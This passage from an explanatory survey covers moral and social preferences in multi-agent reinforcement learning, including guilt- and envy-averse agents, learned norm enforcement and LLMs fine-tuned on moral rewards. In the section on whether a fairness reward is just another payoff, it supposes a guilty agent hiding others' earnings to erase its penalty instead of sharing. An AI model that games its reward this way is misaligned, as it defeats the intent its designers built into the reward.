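Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you, whereas the golden rule is to treat them as you would want them to treat you, whatever they have done. After a partner defects, an agent playing tit-for-tat defects in return, but one following the golden rule cooperates, because it would want the partner to cooperate.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a related preference, *homo moralis*, which asks what would happen if both players made the same choice:

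u = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × (payoff if the other player did the same)

The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how moral the player is. With Axelrod's payoffs, the player values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting against one at 5 − 4κ. It values cooperating with a defector at 3κ and defecting against one at 1. At κ = 0.4, the player defects against cooperators (3.4 against 3) and cooperates with defectors (1.2 against 1), which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. Above κ = 0.5, it cooperates with everyone.

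*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a *homo moralis* and for a purely selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on each set of choices.

Reciprocal Q-augmentation combines the two ideas: its cooperative policy comes close to the golden rule, and its switching rule adds the reciprocity.

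An agent that treats everyone well also doesn't have to work out who deserves it. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports a simulation in which language-model agents were not told one another's moral types. Agents with universal concern survived in all four runs, and reciprocal agents survived in two. With only four runs, the results show little more than that the idea is plausible.

### Giving and taking apples

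Hughes and colleagues ran the first test on their inequity-averse agents. They built three small games modelled on the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with an anonymous stranger. In each, two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button:

| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What pressing it does |
|---|---|---|---|
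| Dictate | All in the left room | Left player | Moves all apples not yet eaten to the right room |
| Give | Twice as many on the left | Left player | Adds apples on the right and leaves the left player's supply alone |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Right player | Removes all apples not yet eaten from the left room |

The episode ends when the players have collected all the apples. Pressing the button never earns a player any apples, so a selfish player should not press it, and the ordinary A3C agents did not. Guilt-averse agents pressed it significantly more often in Dictate and Give. Envious agents pressed it in Take, where it destroyed the richer player's apples.

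Of the three games, only Dictate requires the giver to sacrifice anything. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a giver who hands over one apple loses 1 point and narrows the gap by 2, so in a single round giving is worthwhile only if the guilt weight β is above 0.5. In Give, any positive guilt weight is enough, because the giver loses nothing by helping. In Take, any positive envy weight is enough if the poorer player presses before the richer one gets ahead. Running totals, as in Cleanup, make guilt more powerful than this calculation suggests.

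The player without a button can neither repay a gift nor punish its absence, so strategic reciprocity cannot explain the giving. Intrinsic reciprocity cannot explain it either, because that player has done nothing to deserve thanks. The giving must come from the concern about unequal rewards that the researchers built into the agents. To separate guilt from generosity, another game would have to let an agent give to someone already richer. A guilty agent would refuse, but an altruistic one would give if the gift were free.

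Hughes and colleagues compare the results with people, most of whom give away between 10% and 50% in the Dictator game. The resemblance is loose. In a one-off split, the formula is a straight line up to the point of equality, so a person with β below 0.5 gives nothing and one with β above 0.5 gives exactly half. Explaining offers of 20% or 30% requires a different formula.

### Rules that agents enforce on each other

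Social norms give agents a reason to punish someone for breaking a rule even when the offence did them no harm, which neither reciprocity nor fairness does. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied how agents learn to enforce a rule that the designers supply.

Their agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. Eating a poisonous berry has no effect for 100 steps, but after that every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. An agent has great difficulty tracing the loss to one berry among many, much as agents in Harvest fail to learn that their own picking left the orchard bare.

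A rule against eating berries of the poisonous colour means that an agent can be punished before the poison takes effect. An agent that eats one looks marked to the others, who can hit it with a beam that takes away 35 points. An agent loses 20 points by firing and gains 35 if its target is marked, for a net gain of 15. Firing therefore raises its expected score only when the target is more than 57% likely to be marked. Eating a forbidden berry for its 4 points is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below about 11%, even ignoring the poison.

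Agents benefited from a rule against eating a harmful berry. Adding a second rule, against a harmless berry, made them learn faster and more reliably to punish offenders and avoid forbidden berries, which improved the group's results in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues call the second rule a "silly rule", and had expected it to help because breaking either rule leaves the same mark on the offender, which gives agents more opportunities to practise punishment.

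In the fourth test, these agents punish on behalf of others, but they do so strategically, for a 35-point reward. Without it, they would lose 20 points on each hit and gain nothing.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed both the bounty and the ready-made rule. Every agent can see who punished whom and what the target looked like just before. It trains a classifier, a network that estimates whether the group would punish a given player. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward each time it punishes:

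- a bonus if the classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50% or more
- a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, if the classifier puts it lower

The method needs no access to anyone's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that human drivers and self-driving cars could take part in the same system by honking at each other.

They tested it in Melting Pot's berry-planting game and in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the group cleans up more of one kind than of the other. Both games require the agents to agree on one job and then share the work. Each player takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning, and can turn grey after eating, so free riders are easy to spot. The first hit from the beam freezes a player for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

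Groups of these agents usually settled on one dominant colour of berry or one kind of pollution, and they earned more than ordinary learners. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from aiming the punishment better.

The agents had no preference for good rules over bad ones. The classifier magnifies whatever pattern of punishment appears first, so if early random behaviour happened to favour blue in the berry game, the group learned to punish departures from blue and kept to it, even though no player likes blue best.

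Two changes made the method less effective. When each agent learned only from its own observations of punishment, groups earned less, though still more than ordinary learners. When the classifier kept learning throughout training instead of stopping early, earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval.

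*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm for its own sake from following it to avoid punishment. These agents enforce the norm for its own sake, because punishing in line with the group is itself rewarding, but they obey it only to avoid being punished. A person who endorses a norm both obeys and enforces it for its own sake.

Experiments with people suggest that the classifier captures part of how humans learn norms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* tested whether people who watch others punish can extract a general rule and apply it to new offences, and its title indicates that watching does change how they punish. In *Punish and Voice*, punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. The researchers modelled this with simulated agents that respond to both their payoffs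 and how prominent a norm is. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents receive no such message and must infer the norm from the hits alone.

### Rewards modelled on moral theories

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defined rewards for five moral agents. A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological agent, named after theories that judge acts by rules, loses 5 points for defecting on a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives 0. Two agents are each rewarded for a single virtue, equality or kindness, and the fifth is rewarded for a mix of both. None of the moral agents learns directly from its own payoff.

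In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rewards that depend only on the current round are:

| Agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates, other defects | It defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs of Q-learners played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with each other, but a selfish learner exploited them in every run. The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish learner. However, as with inequity aversion, equally bad outcomes for both agents satisfy its reward, and two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs. With longer training they slowly moved to cooperation, which their reward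 does not explain.

The deontological agent cooperates even after its opponent defects, although its rule does not require this. After a defection, cooperating and defecting both earn 0. All value estimates start at 0, and under the published learning rule the estimates for these two moves stay there, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program broke them in favour of defection, the same reward would produce tit-for-tat.

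Other mixtures of agents gave more encouraging results. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), certain types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperation.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) applied similar rewards to a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it. The model read a description of the Prisoner's Dilemma that avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect", chose one of two labelled actions, and learned from the rewards using PPO. Its opponent either played tit-for-tat or was another copy of the model that was also being trained.

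The deontological model learned to almost never defect against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. Models trained on the selfish reward for the first half of training partly unlearned their selfish behavior during the second half, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained only on a moral reward.

Tennant and colleagues then gave the models four other games, with new labels for the actions. The deontological model kept its rule, defecting mostly on players who had just defected. The utilitarian model cooperated almost always, even in a game where maximising the total required defecting. The researchers suggest that it had learned a habit of cooperating, which happened to maximise the total in the game it trained on. They also suggest that the model may not be able to take the opponent's last move into account.

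The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, because it had tied what it learned partly to the labels. It tended to repeat its trained pattern of choices in unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no payoffs.

*MoralReason* (2025) trained a language model on moral dilemmas and found that utilitarian and deontological training changed its answers to unseen dilemmas, while virtue ethics was harder to teach. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language-model agents often fail to act morally when doing so leaves them worse off, even when the moral stakes are explicit.

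### How the agents do on the tests

Few researchers have run all five tests, but most of the answers follow from the rules that define each agent. The table assumes that the agent can recognise its situation, has had time to learn in it, and has social preferences strong enough to affect its choices.

| Agents | Give with no return possible | Cooperate in a known last round | Help the powerless | Punish for a third party | Cooperate with a partner that always cooperates |
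|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators and other selfish learners | No | No | No | Only for gain | No |
| amTFT | If it raises the total | Yes | If it raises the total | No | Yes |
| Niceness imitators | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Guilt-averse agents | To someone poorer | Yes | If poorer | No | Yes |
| Envious agents | No | No | No | If the offender is ahead of them | No |
| Altruistic agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | If others gain from it | Yes |
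| Learners of public sanctions | If the group punishes refusal | No | If the group punishes refusal | Yes | While the group enforces it |

Experiments support some of these entries. Innovators became selfish again when they lost their imitators, as strategic reciprocity predicts. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators began to exploit partners whose cooperation had become predictable, so they fail the fifth test even though they are rewarded for reciprocating.

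Imitators come closest to intrinsic reciprocity because they repay kindness even when doing so brings no future benefit. But they are also penalized for being kinder than the innovator, which is not part of that motive.

amTFT passes the second test for an odd reason. Its switching rule has no clock, so it cannot take advantage of the last round. A selfish designer who knew when the game would end could add one line of code to make it defect there. The same agent would press the button in Give, because its cooperative policy values the partner's points as much as its own.

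LOLA can also seem to care about others when it doesn't. Its update assumes that its partner is learning, so it may keep reciprocating with a partner that will never change. An agent that rewards others for cooperating, such as LIO, has no such reason to continue, because it gains nothing by rewarding a recipient that has stopped learning.

An agent can appear to help the powerless because it is rewarded for changing another's behaviour, as when the social influence reward led one to open a trapped agent's box. If the box had started open with the other agent outside, the same reward could have favoured locking that agent in. A fair version of the third test needs a case like this, where helping has less influence than harming.

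### Is a reward for fairness just another payoff?

One view is that none of these agents cares about anyone, because each learns to maximise a numerical reward. Adding a guilt term to that reward turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, which the agent then plays as selfishly as any other agent would. When it gives up apples, it does so because this increases its total reward, which includes the guilt term.

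The objection is stronger if the agent could remove its guilt without helping anyone. Guilt depends on the rewards the agent observes other players receiving. If a guilty agent could press a button that hid their earnings, and hidden earnings counted as equal to its own, pressing it would remove the penalty as effectively as sharing would. An agent that cared about the others would have a reason not to press it.

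Economists such as Fehr and Schmidt also describe people using a term for other people's payoffs. If such a term makes an agent selfish, then a person whose choices fit the formula is selfish too, as is anyone who gives to charity and feels better for it. This argument would rule out altruism in everyone, so it can't distinguish people from these agents. People also avoid information that would make them feel obliged, for example by crossing the street to miss someone collecting for charity.

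The objection also confuses who has a preference with what the preference is about. If I wish for you to recover from an illness, the wish is mine and its fulfilment pleases me, but it is about your health. Likewise, an agent's reward belongs to the agent whatever it measures. Calling both rewards "payoffs" hides the fact that the utilitarian reward depends directly on the partner's payoff, while the imitators' reward depends on whether two scores match.

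This comparison shows that a reward term does not rule out concern for others, but it gives no reason to think that the agents have such concern. The economists' formula summarises the choices of people who already have families, friends and feelings, and nobody infers from the formula alone that a person cares. In an agent, the formula comes first and produces the choices.

Designers often stop the learning before they test an agent. The frozen policy then receives no reward and maximises nothing, but it keeps the dispositions that training left in it. Calling such an agent "selfish over changed payoffs" describes how it came to behave as it does, and its disposition can differ from the reward that trained it. The utilitarian language model, for example, was rewarded according to the total payoff but learned to cooperate even when that made the total smaller.

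### What behaviour can settle

An agent's behaviour can rule out some motives. If an innovator turns selfish when its imitators are absent, it was not cooperating out of concern for them. An agent that presses the button in Dictate is not seeking repayment. Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the partner's wealth, the partner's past conduct or the number of rounds left, can also show what an agent responds to.

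Matching behaviour is much weaker evidence. Four of Tennant and colleagues' moral agents had different rewards but behaved identically towards one another in all three games the researchers tried. They would behave differently only in a game designed to distinguish them. For example, if cooperating lowers the players' total payoff, a utilitarian agent should defect and a kind one should not.

Even forgiveness can come from self-interest. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), each agent learns how likely it should be to cooperate after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. The agents all ended up defecting when they learned at the same rate, but settled on generous tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied. This strategy sometimes cooperates with a partner that has just defected, and the agents adopted it although nothing in their payoffs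 rewarded generosity.

The same doubt applies to people. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human norm enforcement may come from a simple reaction, in which familiar behaviour makes an observer feel good and therefore friendly, and unfamiliar behaviour does the opposite. If so, a bystander who scolds a rule-breaker may not be thinking of the victim.

Researchers can read an artificial agent's reward function and inspect its trained network, which psychologists can't do with people. The reward function shows what the designer encouraged, and tests in new games show what the agent learned, but neither shows whether the agent feels anything. Hughes and colleagues describe their two penalties only as "reductionist models" of envy and guilt.
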